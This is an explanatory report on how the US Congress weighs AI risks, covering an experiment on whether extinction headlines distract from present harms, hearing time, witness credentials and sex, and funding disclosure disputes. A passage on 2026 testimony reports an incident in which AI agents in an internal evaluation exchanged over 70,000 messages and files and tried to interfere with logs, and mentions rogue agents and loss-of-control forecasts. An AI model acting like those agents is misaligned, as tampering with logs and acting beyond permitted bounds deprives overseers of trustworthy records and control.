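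Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

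The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms, shown in the table, should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
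| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would pass that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

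Only one result suggests that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. The effect didn't recur in the third study, which is the better guide because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one drawn at random. The other changes in the table are all small increases. People in the third study also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

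The article's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction after people read five headlines once. The results don't rule out a small effect, or a larger one from months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, is less cautious and treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

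No independent replication or direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still describes the question as contested. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Why committees may behave differently

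Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee has to divide its hours between them. If a subcommittee spends two of its six AI hearings on extinction, it may hold fewer on biased lending even though its members worry about that as much as before. Talk of extinction would then have drawn the subcommittee's attention away from present harms, even though the Zurich result held for every member.

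A survey that averages thousands of people can also miss the effect of an extinction warning on Congress, because a hearing depends mainly on its chair, and alarming one chair can change what a whole committee does. In September 2026, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. Unnamed sources said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction.

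The sources also thought this bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. This is the best available example of the scarcity the critics describe. If Congress will pass one AI bill at most, anything left out of it has to wait, and an extinction warning had done the most to set this bill's subject. But there is no sign that a bias bill was about to pass and was displaced by this one.

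Hearings are less scarce than laws. In 2023 Congress held 156 hearings on climate, environment and energy, according to *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of hearing transcripts. AI had far fewer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings after Altman's hearing in May 2023, on subjects from human rights to intellectual property. A committee chair who wanted another hearing on bias could probably have held one.

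Some talk of extinction also takes place in settings where present harms wouldn't have been discussed anyway. The House committee that watched the *Matrix* clip exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so it wouldn't have spent that morning on American mortgage software.

Time is much tighter inside a single hearing. Blumenthal's six sessions in 2023 and 2024 lasted about 15 hours in all, or two and a half hours each. In July 2023, questions about superhuman machines took up time that senators could have spent on lending or policing, but so did questions about Taiwan and musicians' pay.

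Leach, who read all six transcripts, agrees with the critics that the hearings sidelined present harms, but she mostly blames ideas other than extinction. Industry witnesses and senators kept saying that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable and that America needed to stay ahead of China. Even Russell added to the talk of benefits by estimating what the technology could be worth. Leach grouped passages by theme and quoted typical ones but didn't report how much time each theme took, so her study doesn't show which idea mattered most. It suggests that taking extinction off the agenda wouldn't automatically give that time to people harmed by AI.

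At a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help" on 3 March 2026, industry witnesses steered the discussion away from doomsday and towards robots, manufacturing and health care, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

Rules on present harms and rules on catastrophic risk sometimes face the same opponents. In September 2025, Republican witnesses told a House Judiciary subcommittee that federal law should override state rules on AI. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that the options one of them outlined included overriding state rules on frontier models and on algorithmic bias.

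Committees couldn't settle which risks to put first by asking experts, because the experts disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 and disinformation at 22.1. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

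The survey results may still matter to Congress because of elections. If voters continue to worry most about immediate harms, no matter what they read about extinction, members seeking their votes have a reason to keep those harms on the agenda.

### What a count of hearings would need

Nobody seems to have published a count of how much hearing time each kind of warning has received. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation and 70 committee reports that mentioned AI in the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but didn't sort them by type of harm. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a forum post from January, used a language model to score members' public statements. It found about 20 members who took human-level AI seriously and 151 with no substantial statement on AI. These figures suggest that talk of extinction didn't dominate discussion in Congress before that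 summer's incidents, though they count members rather than hearing time.

Titles and committee names are a poor guide to whether a hearing dealt with AI. *Hearings*, a small online tracker, includes any meeting with AI in its title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed a House Judiciary session on enlarging the Supreme Court because the subcommittee that held it also handles AI. A search by title would miss a hearing on lending that turned to automated credit decisions halfway through.

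Transcripts would be better. *CoCoHD* has 32,697 of them from 1997 to 2024, covering the years before and after ChatGPT's release. It also measures whether energy hearings leaned towards fossil fuels or clean power, and that method could be adapted to AI. *C-QUERI* (2025), a similar dataset that separates questions from answers, contains only transcripts available by April 2022, before the extinction debate reached Congress. It also warns that official transcripts can appear late and that the accompanying data sometimes omits witnesses. The 2026 hearings will be hard to study for a while, and it may never be possible to study Schumer's closed forums this way.

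The count should treat each exchange separately, because a single session can cover many topics. According to the Office of Rep. Min, members at the House Oversight roundtable in April 2026 raised military uses and the climate as well as fears of destruction. Two people would need to label each exchange independently as present harm, catastrophic risk or something else, such as China or economic benefits. Any categories they often disagreed on would need revising.

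Even with good labels, the answer would depend on the measure. Suppose a committee spent 10 of its 20 hours on AI discussing present harms before 2023, and 15 of 60 afterwards. Present harms gained five hours, but their share fell from half to a quarter. Critics of the extinction warnings would cite the share and their opponents the hours, but neither figure shows what the committee would have done without the warnings.

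A researcher could estimate this effect by comparing committees that heard the warnings early with similar ones that didn't, before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. Ban and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study the closing of Congress's technology office. If time on present harms fell in the first set of committees and held steady in the second, that would support the critics. The comparison would need to cover the bills that committees amended and voted on as well as hearings, since committees seem to have the least time for that work on bills.

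## Whose expertise counts: credentials, prestige and demographics

Even an exact count of hearing time wouldn't show how much weight members gave to witnesses. In July 2023 Blumenthal asked Bengio, whose field is neural networks, about threats to the 2024 election. Bengio suggested that social media companies open accounts only for people who had proved their identity, ideally in person. Russell answered with ideas from accounting, property registers and the courts. Neither man was known for studying elections. In 2019 House members had asked Buolamwini, also a computer scientist, mostly about software that analyses faces.

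Part of the explanation is that one hearing was about facial recognition and the other about AI as a whole. Some critics think that prestige, sex and race also help decide which scholars Congress treats as authorities on AI in general and which it hears only on AI's effects.

### How members introduced the witnesses

In the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Cummings introduced Buolamwini as "Ms. Joy Buolamwini", founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. He didn't mention her research or her degrees from Georgia Tech, Oxford and MIT. She opened her own testimony by saying that she worked at MIT and had found some of the largest racial biases yet measured in commercial AI systems.

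Four years later, Blumenthal spent about 125 words on Bengio, according to the transcript *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2023). He credited Bengio with many of the discoveries behind modern AI and said that listing his awards would probably take the rest of the afternoon. About 100 words on Russell covered his first-class physics degree, his doctorate, his posts at Berkeley and an adjunct professorship in neurological surgery. Blumenthal had already called the panel "three true experts" and described Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI".

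Much of the difference may come from the two chairmen's habits. Cummings introduced every witness with just a name and a post. Ferguson, a full professor, got 18 words, mostly the name of his law school. But Cummings did care about titles. When he called Cedric Alexander "Mr.", he corrected himself to "Doctor" and said that after attending a number of graduations he wanted to give people their credit. William Lacy Clay, a Missouri Democrat, apparently called Buolamwini "Doctor", although she had no doctorate until 2022. Blumenthal called Bengio both "Mr." and "professor".

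A fairer test would compare Blumenthal's introduction of Bengio with his introductions of Hartzog and Mitchell, who warned the same subcommittee about present harms.

Members' questions are better evidence of how much they trusted a witness, and in 2019 they treated Buolamwini as a technical authority on face analysis. Clay asked her whether Amazon had corrected its product's faults. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked how the government should test such software and who should approve it. Buolamwini suggested NIST, although she had criticized its test data. Buolamwini was the only computer scientist at the witness table when Alexander told the committee that vendors should have to meet the standard "the scientists" there were describing.

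### A tally of 15 academic witnesses

A small tally compares the two groups by rank, field and sex. It covers the 15 academic witnesses, including borderline cases, at the ten hearings in the first table and the Senate Homeland Security hearings of March and November 2023. Posts are those the witnesses held when they testified, according to committee lists, transcripts and the witnesses themselves. Sex is based on the titles and pronouns in those records. The tally counts only two prizes, the Turing Award and the Nobel.

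The present-harms group consists of Buolamwini, Ferguson, Garvie, Harris, Hartzog, Marcus, Vallor and Venkatasubramanian. Bengio, Russell and Toner warned mainly about catastrophic risk. Acemoglu, Hu, Jarvis and Ohm fit neither group.

| Main warning | Witnesses | Fields | Professors | Laureates when they testified | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 8 | Law 3, computer science 2, philosophy 1, psychology 1, sociology 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
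| Catastrophic risk | 3 | Computer science 2, policy research 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | Law 2, economics 1, journalism 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

About a third of the witnesses in each of the first two groups were women, and each group included two computer scientists. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was the only witness who was already a laureate when he testified. Acemoglu shared the economics Nobel eleven months after his hearing. LeCun, also a Turing Award winner, spoke at a Senate Intelligence hearing outside this set.

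Rank and sex seem more closely linked. Two of the 11 professors were women, compared with three of the four other witnesses. If rank and sex were unrelated, at least three of those four would be women by chance about one time in 13. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the pattern depends on counting people such as Garvie and Toner as academics.

The table leaves out race because most of the entries would be guesses. A tally should include race only where a witness has volunteered it, as Buolamwini did when she told the House committee that she was "a woman of color under the age of 30".

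Fifteen people are too few to show much about how Congress chooses its experts. Even if half of the possible candidates were women, three picked at random would include at most one woman half the time. If Toner were moved to another group, there would be no women among the catastrophic-risk witnesses.

Counting every witness on a panel, including executives and advocates, gives a larger sample. Ban and colleagues' much larger study sorted witnesses by employer, so it doesn't help here. Ten AI panels from 2019 to 2026, including the House Science hearing of June 2019, had 37 witnesses, and 13 were women. At the two 2019 hearings, on facial recognition and on AI's effects on society, six of the nine witnesses were women. At the hearings of July 2023 and September 2026, which dealt largely with loss of control, all eight were men. These are the most extreme cases, and choosing them after seeing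 the numbers exaggerates the contrast.

Witness panels can be mostly male even if committee staff don't prefer men. The 2021 AI Index, a Stanford report, found that women held about 16 per cent of the tenure-track AI posts at the universities it surveyed. Two professors drawn at random from that group would both be men about 70 per cent of the time. The report also found that 2.4 per cent of US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2019 were African American. If staff consider only leading AI professors, the panel will probably reflect the field's demographics.

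### The argument that Congress passed over early warnings

Some critics see a longer history behind these numbers. In "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI", published in Rolling Stone in August 2023, Lorena O'Neil profiled Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, the information scholar Safiya Noble and others. She wrote that women, many of them Black or brown, had been documenting damage from AI for years, but that the press and politicians paid attention much faster when famous men began to warn about a different danger in 2023.

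There were early warnings. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Black computer scientist at Harvard, reported that searches for names more common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. In 2018 Noble published *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search results.

Some of these women also suffered professionally for speaking out. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She says the company fired her, and Google says she resigned. Two months later, Google fired Mitchell, who had led its ethics team with Gebru. When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 about the people who had raised the alarm at Google before him, he said their concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his.

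The 2019 transcript contains a small example of the same problem. When Alexander gave the committee the error rates from *Gender Shades*, he credited the New York Times, which had reported on the study. The study's lead author was on the same panel and had given her opening statement a few minutes earlier.

But Buolamwini testified twice in 2019, four years before Bengio and Russell appeared, and the second hearing was about AI in general. So "passed over" can't mean that Congress never asked these scholars. If the complaint is that Congress listened and then did nothing, it applies as much to Bengio's proposals as to hers.

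The remaining complaint is about how fast and how widely people paid attention, and this is hard to attribute to sex or race. ChatGPT arrived between the two sets of warnings and would have made any later warning about AI more newsworthy. A better test would look at women who warned about catastrophe and men who warned about present harms. Toner, a woman, warned about extinction, and senators called her as a witness in 2024 largely because she had sat on OpenAI's board. Hartzog, a man with a chair in law, warned about present harms and never became as well known as Bengio. These two cases suggest that subject and inside experience matter as well, but they are far too few to rule out bias.

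### When technical rank is relevant

Eminent computer scientists are most worth listening to about what AI systems will be able to do. Such forecasts depend on knowing which obstacles researchers expect to overcome, which methods have stopped working and how much more computing power might help. People who have trained such systems for decades should know more about this than a lawyer does. In 2023, for example, Bengio said that better reasoning might be one breakthrough away, and his remark held up well.

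His knowledge of neural networks helps much less in judging whether prosecutors will tell a defendant about a face search. Garvie had interviewed public defenders about this. A committee that treats the inventor of a technology as the authority on all its effects will get a confident answer from someone who knows little more than the members do.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the danger of AI. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, they judge independently, and a senator starts out undecided. If two say yes and one says no, the chance that yes is correct is (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 70 per cent, the same as if the senator had heard from only one of them, who said yes.

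Nobody knows whether 70 per cent is a fair figure either, because eminent scientists make bad forecasts about their own subjects. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later. Russell's own example of a famous failed prediction came from a Nobel laureate, Rutherford, who was wrong about atomic power.

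Rank matters less when other people can check a finding. Buolamwini was a graduate student when she ran *Gender Shades*, yet IBM and Microsoft changed their products after repeating her tests. At the 2019 hearing, Clay asked Guliani whether the ACLU had shared the method behind its test of Amazon's software. She said a Stanford professor had verified the results, and that the ACLU had kept the mug shots private to protect the people in them. Buolamwini then said that her photographs and method were public. Members had to trust the professor's verification of the ACLU test, but they could have had someone repeat Buolamwini's audit.

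This isn't possible for the largest claims about catastrophe, because they concern systems that nobody has built. Members rely on reputation instead, which probably explains much of the difference between a nine-word introduction and a 125-word one. A record of past forecasts would be a better credential than a prize. Committees could ask each witness for dated past predictions and publish them beside the biography.

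### Former laboratory staff and evaluators

By 2026 committees were turning to people who knew the AI companies from inside or had tested their systems. Witnesses at a House Homeland Security hearing in December 2025 included Logan Graham, who worked on testing for dangerous abilities at Anthropic, and Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google (Lee, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*). The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) lists another Google executive, the head of an industry association and the founder of a security start-up as witnesses at its June hearing. On 30 September Ohm was the only professor on a panel with two evaluators and a former OpenAI employee. Even Sanders's private briefing that month included a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach, alongside Hinton and Tegmark.

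The change had begun by 2024, when Toner and Saunders testified as insiders, but the influence that one insider with no academic standing had in 2026 was new. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he quit, gave up his equity and posted on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Coxon had no prize or professorship, but he had given up money to speak, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. However, one senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

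Insiders and evaluators can answer some questions that professors can't. In 2019 an outsider could test face software by buying access from the vendor, as the ACLU did. The July 2026 breach happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a university researcher had no product to buy and examine, and the evidence was in the company's logs. METR investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, so Painter could tell senators that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and had tried to interfere with the logs. He said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He also told senators that agents now work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often can't supervise them in detail and companies use AI to watch AI, as Krishnan reported.

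Former employees have a different kind of knowledge, of how a company behaves and what its staff say to each other. Kokotajlo quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Selsam had published this himself, but Kokotajlo, having worked at OpenAI, was well placed to know that it mattered.

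This access has limits that a senator could easily miss. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to letting an inspector into Jurassic Park to look into one death while refusing to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that many incidents might never become public. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, more than two years before the breach.

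Current employees know more, but they risk their jobs by talking. OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The firings came up on 5 October at a hearing of the New York City Council, not Congress. Morgan Dwyer, an OpenAI official, told the council that the company protected staff who reported safety concerns, and that she didn't know whether the researchers had been dismissed for sharing information.

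Inside knowledge is also a weaker basis for predictions than for reports of what happened. At the same council hearing, Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that people would lose control of AI on the current path. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that the companies' representatives couldn't say how large the risk was. Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, but this estimate was still a judgment, like Bengio's or LeCun's. By contrast, someone else with the logs could check Painter's figures on the breach.

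Professors still have some advantages on these panels. Ohm could explain why hacking laws might not cover a break-in that no person intended without having access to OpenAI. A tenured professor can also criticise a company without losing a job or a contract for access. But a university researcher who wanted to verify METR's account would need the same logs, and OpenAI decides who sees them.

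## Funding disclosures and charges of conflict of interest

An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its logs has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a professor whose laboratory depends on a grant may feel the same way about the donor. The House requires witnesses to disclose some of this funding. The Senate has no such rule, and most of the best-known academic testimony about AI since 2023 took place there.

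### What House witnesses must disclose

The Truth in Testimony rule is clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI. Part A applies to every witness, while parts B and C apply only to witnesses who don't testify on behalf of a government.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Witnesses send written testimony in advance, as far as practicable |
| B(i) | They attach a CV |
| B(ii) | They list federal grants and contracts, and any grants, contracts or payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months |
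| B(iii) | They state whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject |
| C | They give the amount and source of each federal grant or contract, and the amount and country of each foreign payment |
| D | The committee publishes the statements online 24 hours ahead if practicable, and at the latest one day after the witness appears |

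The House has widened its disclosure rule for witnesses. In 2015 it added funding from foreign governments, after the New York Times reported that they were giving money to Washington think tanks, according to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. It added fiduciary roles in January 2021, so Buolamwini, Ferguson and Garvie testified under a narrower rule in 2019. Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, illustrated the gap in the earlier rule with Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who had left one of her positions off her form when she testified about NATO. *H. Res. 5* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) carried the House's rules over into the present Congress with some amendments, and the next House will vote on its own rules in January 2027.

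Most private money falls outside the rule. A witness doesn't have to list a foundation grant, a company's research gift, a consulting fee or shares of any value in an AI company, though an unpaid seat on a company's advisory board counts as a fiduciary role. In 2021, 47 House Republicans proposed a resolution to make witnesses disclose more, but LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021) describes it as covering federal and foreign money. The resolution never left the Rules Committee.

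Witnesses also decide for themselves which grants relate to the hearing. Those who testify as individuals don't have to list money that went to their employers. POGO called this "a huge loophole" because these witnesses still benefit from their employer's reputation. A Rules Committee spokesman told the group that the requirement depends on how the committee words its invitation. Professors usually testify as individuals, so their disclosures seldom include their university's other grants.

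POGO checked disclosure forms from three House committees for 2016 to 2018. About 77 per cent of the non-government witnesses before the Armed Services Committee had no form online. Before the Appropriations Committee, only seven witnesses reported foreign funding, and three of them gave details. Witnesses now sign a form warning that knowingly giving false information is a crime, but POGO found no penalty for breaking the disclosure rule itself beyond possible criticism from a member. Its review predates the 2021 changes and didn't cover AI hearings, so compliance may have improved.

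### One professor's form

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, testified to a House Oversight subcommittee on 8 March 2023. His *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (Madry, 2023) listed six research grants.

| Subject of the grant | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed robust AI | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | $3,657,619 |
| Testing models in synthetic environments | Singapore | $775,000 |
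| Explainable machine learning | Air Force Research Laboratory | $666,667 |
| An environment for developing robust AI | Air Force Research Laboratory | $450,000 |
| Foundations of deep learning | National Science Foundation | $100,000 |
| Trustworthy AI | Air Force Research Laboratory | $28,654 |

Madry's five federal grants total about $4.9 million, 98 per cent of it from two military research bodies. A member of Congress who knew this could have asked whether the funding affected his views on AI in defence. Madry testified on his own behalf and wrote "N/A" for both the organisations he represented and his fiduciary roles.

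The House didn't ask Madry about private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that critics accuse of steering AI policy, recommended a grant of $1.43 million over three years for his research on adversarial robustness, or making AI systems harder to fool. That is nearly twice what Singapore gave, but the rule wouldn't have covered it regardless of when it was paid. The rule didn't cover company gifts either, although Madry's title, Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing, includes the name of a maker of chip-design software. It also applied only to the past, so it didn't cover his later role at OpenAI, which announced in October 2023 that he was leading its new team on catastrophic risks.

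Madry answered what the House asked, and other academics did much the same. Isbell (2022), a professor and computing dean, used the same form for a House Science hearing on trustworthy AI. The Energy and Commerce Committee has its own form, which for a June 2025 hearing covered the period since January 2020, well beyond the 36 months in the rule. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Ramzanali (2025) stated that he was testifying as "self" and answered "N/A" to the question about grants. He directed AI policy work at Vanderbilt University, but his answer covered only his own funding.

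Senate witnesses don't have to file a funding disclosure unless a committee asks for one. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and $2.4 million in 2017 to Bengio's institute in Montréal. No Senate-wide rule required either man to mention these grants when he testified in July 2023. Senators can ask witnesses about their financial interests at a hearing, but a short answer can leave out a lot, as Marcus later complained about Altman's answer on his OpenAI equity.

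### The charge against Open Philanthropy's network

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) is the best-known account of this money. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about extinction from AI.

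Politico described two routes by which money reached Congress, one of them through expert organisations. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked. In the spring of 2023 it gave $15.5 million to RAND, which Matheny ran, and he could spend that money as he saw fit. He testified before the House Science Committee (2023) on 22 June, a few weeks after the second RAND grant. The disclosure rule covered RAND's related federal contracts but not that grant. In September he joined a trust that helps to govern Anthropic.

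The same month, two of the three witnesses at a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing (2023) came from these organisations, Jeff Alstott from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That spring Alstott had emailed outsiders a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients of the email to keep the plan off the public internet, which RAND said was because it wasn't final.

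Funding also reached Congress through staff. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical knowledge to work in government. Fellows worked for three senators who were helping Schumer with AI legislation and for Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Staff find witnesses and draft questions, so a fellow could affect a hearing more than any one witness. But Politico reported no case of a fellow choosing a witness, and Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on licensing.

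Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Venkatasubramanian, who had testified beside Matheny that March, said the network's influence was "all kind of hidden".

RAND and CSET replied that donors had no say in their conclusions. Open Philanthropy said its OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to charity. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or steer them to particular offices, and pointed out that other groups also paid for congressional fellows. Horizon's answer was incomplete, because a 2022 Open Philanthropy document about the fellowship had said it would consider people who shared its interest in global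 catastrophic risks, although the document also said the programme valued "ideological diversity".

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly" wielding influence. That word overstates the secrecy, since much of the evidence came from the websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. Information about the funding was public, but a senator listening to a witness had to know where to find it.

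Politico's account focused more on think tanks and congressional staff than on professors. Among the academic witnesses, Toner matches it most closely, but her record does not fit well with the claim that the network serves large laboratories. As a member of OpenAI's board, she voted in November 2023 to remove Altman, and in 2024 she told senators that companies like OpenAI were taking unacceptable risks.

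### Do licences protect the largest companies?

The claim that this money serves large laboratories depends mostly on licensing. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had run the follow-up face audit with Buolamwini, told Politico that few companies could cope with a licensing system. Such a system would therefore entrench those that could, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus had warned senators about this kind of regulatory capture.

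Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued the reverse. He said rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost the richest companies most and would not apply to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

Raji and Levine were imagining different laws. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. If every developer needs a licence, Raji is right. If only developers of the most powerful models need one, Levine is right about most start-ups, which would pay nothing, but a new company trying to build such a model would still face a cost that its established rivals could easily afford. Congress could reduce that problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by paying for the tests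 itself.

The companies' own positions don't settle the matter. Altman asked the Senate for licences in May 2023, which fits the theory, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed them that June because they looked "like picking winners". Several of Open Philanthropy's experts recommended licensing after Clark had publicly rejected it, which would be odd if they had been working for Anthropic's benefit.

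### Two letters from members of Congress

On 14 December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, which was setting up an AI safety institute. They criticised NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition, and complained that outside safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy". *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. The letter didn't make that connection, so it is stronger evidence of members' doubts about the quality of safety research than of objections to RAND's donors.

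On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit organisation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His complaint was only distantly related to the Open Philanthropy dispute. He argued that the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who try to influence American policy on behalf of foreign governments and organisations. He noted that the centre had spoken at one of Schumer's closed forums, had lobbied in Washington and was hosting a conference with the British government's AI safety institute.

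The evidence showed a close relationship, but Cruz cited no payment or instruction from the British government. The Act can apply without payment if a group acts at a foreign government's request, and Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether the centre had done so. The centre said it knew of his request for an investigation.

Cruz also treated warnings about present harms and catastrophic risk as one. He wrote that some academics defined the risks of AI as disinformation, bias and environmental harm, citing a report led by Bengio and quoting Bengio on fake news. He said the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy". A researcher known for fearing extinction could therefore face an accusation that Republicans more often made against scholars of bias. The committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, presented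 the matter as a European attempt to hold back American technology.

### Who pays for research on AI ethics

Scholars of present harms face a similar charge, mostly from other academics. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" in universities to avoid legally binding rules. Two years later Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's.

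Technology companies did fund academic work on AI ethics. In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. That year Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to spend up to $10 million each on research into fairness in AI, while Amazon was attacking Buolamwini's audit. The university said its institute would be independent, and the NSF said Amazon would have no part in choosing the grants. Those are real safeguards, but a researcher may still wonder whether criticizing Amazon will hurt their next application.

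A House witness who received one of the joint grants would have to report the federal money, but the rule does not require the witness to name the company that shared the cost.

Whittaker still worked for Google when she criticised the large AI companies before the House Science Committee in June 2019, and she left the following month. Her salary evidently didn't stop her from criticising them. Google's dismissal of Mitchell two years later suggests that others had reason to be more careful, because an employer can end a researcher's access and income at once.

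Foundations also fund work on present harms. DAIR, the institute that published the critics' reply to the pause letter, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. CSET's $97 million is about 26 times as much. The comparison is rough because CSET is a think tank and DAIR a small research institute, but it fits Raji's complaint that the groups concerned with civil rights were much less organised and had far less money. In September 2023 several of these groups, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the ACLU, held their own briefing at the Capitol with Cory Booker.

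The closest match in Congress to the attack on Open Philanthropy was a 2024 report by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee. According to The College Fix, they accused the NSF of paying universities, including Michigan, Wisconsin and MIT, to build AI tools that governments and large companies could use to censor opinions. The NSF denied engaging in censorship. The projects dealt with online misinformation, so the accusation concerned a related group of scholars rather than those who study lending or face recognition. House witnesses must disclose grants like these if they relate to the hearing, but need not disclose private gifts.

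### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

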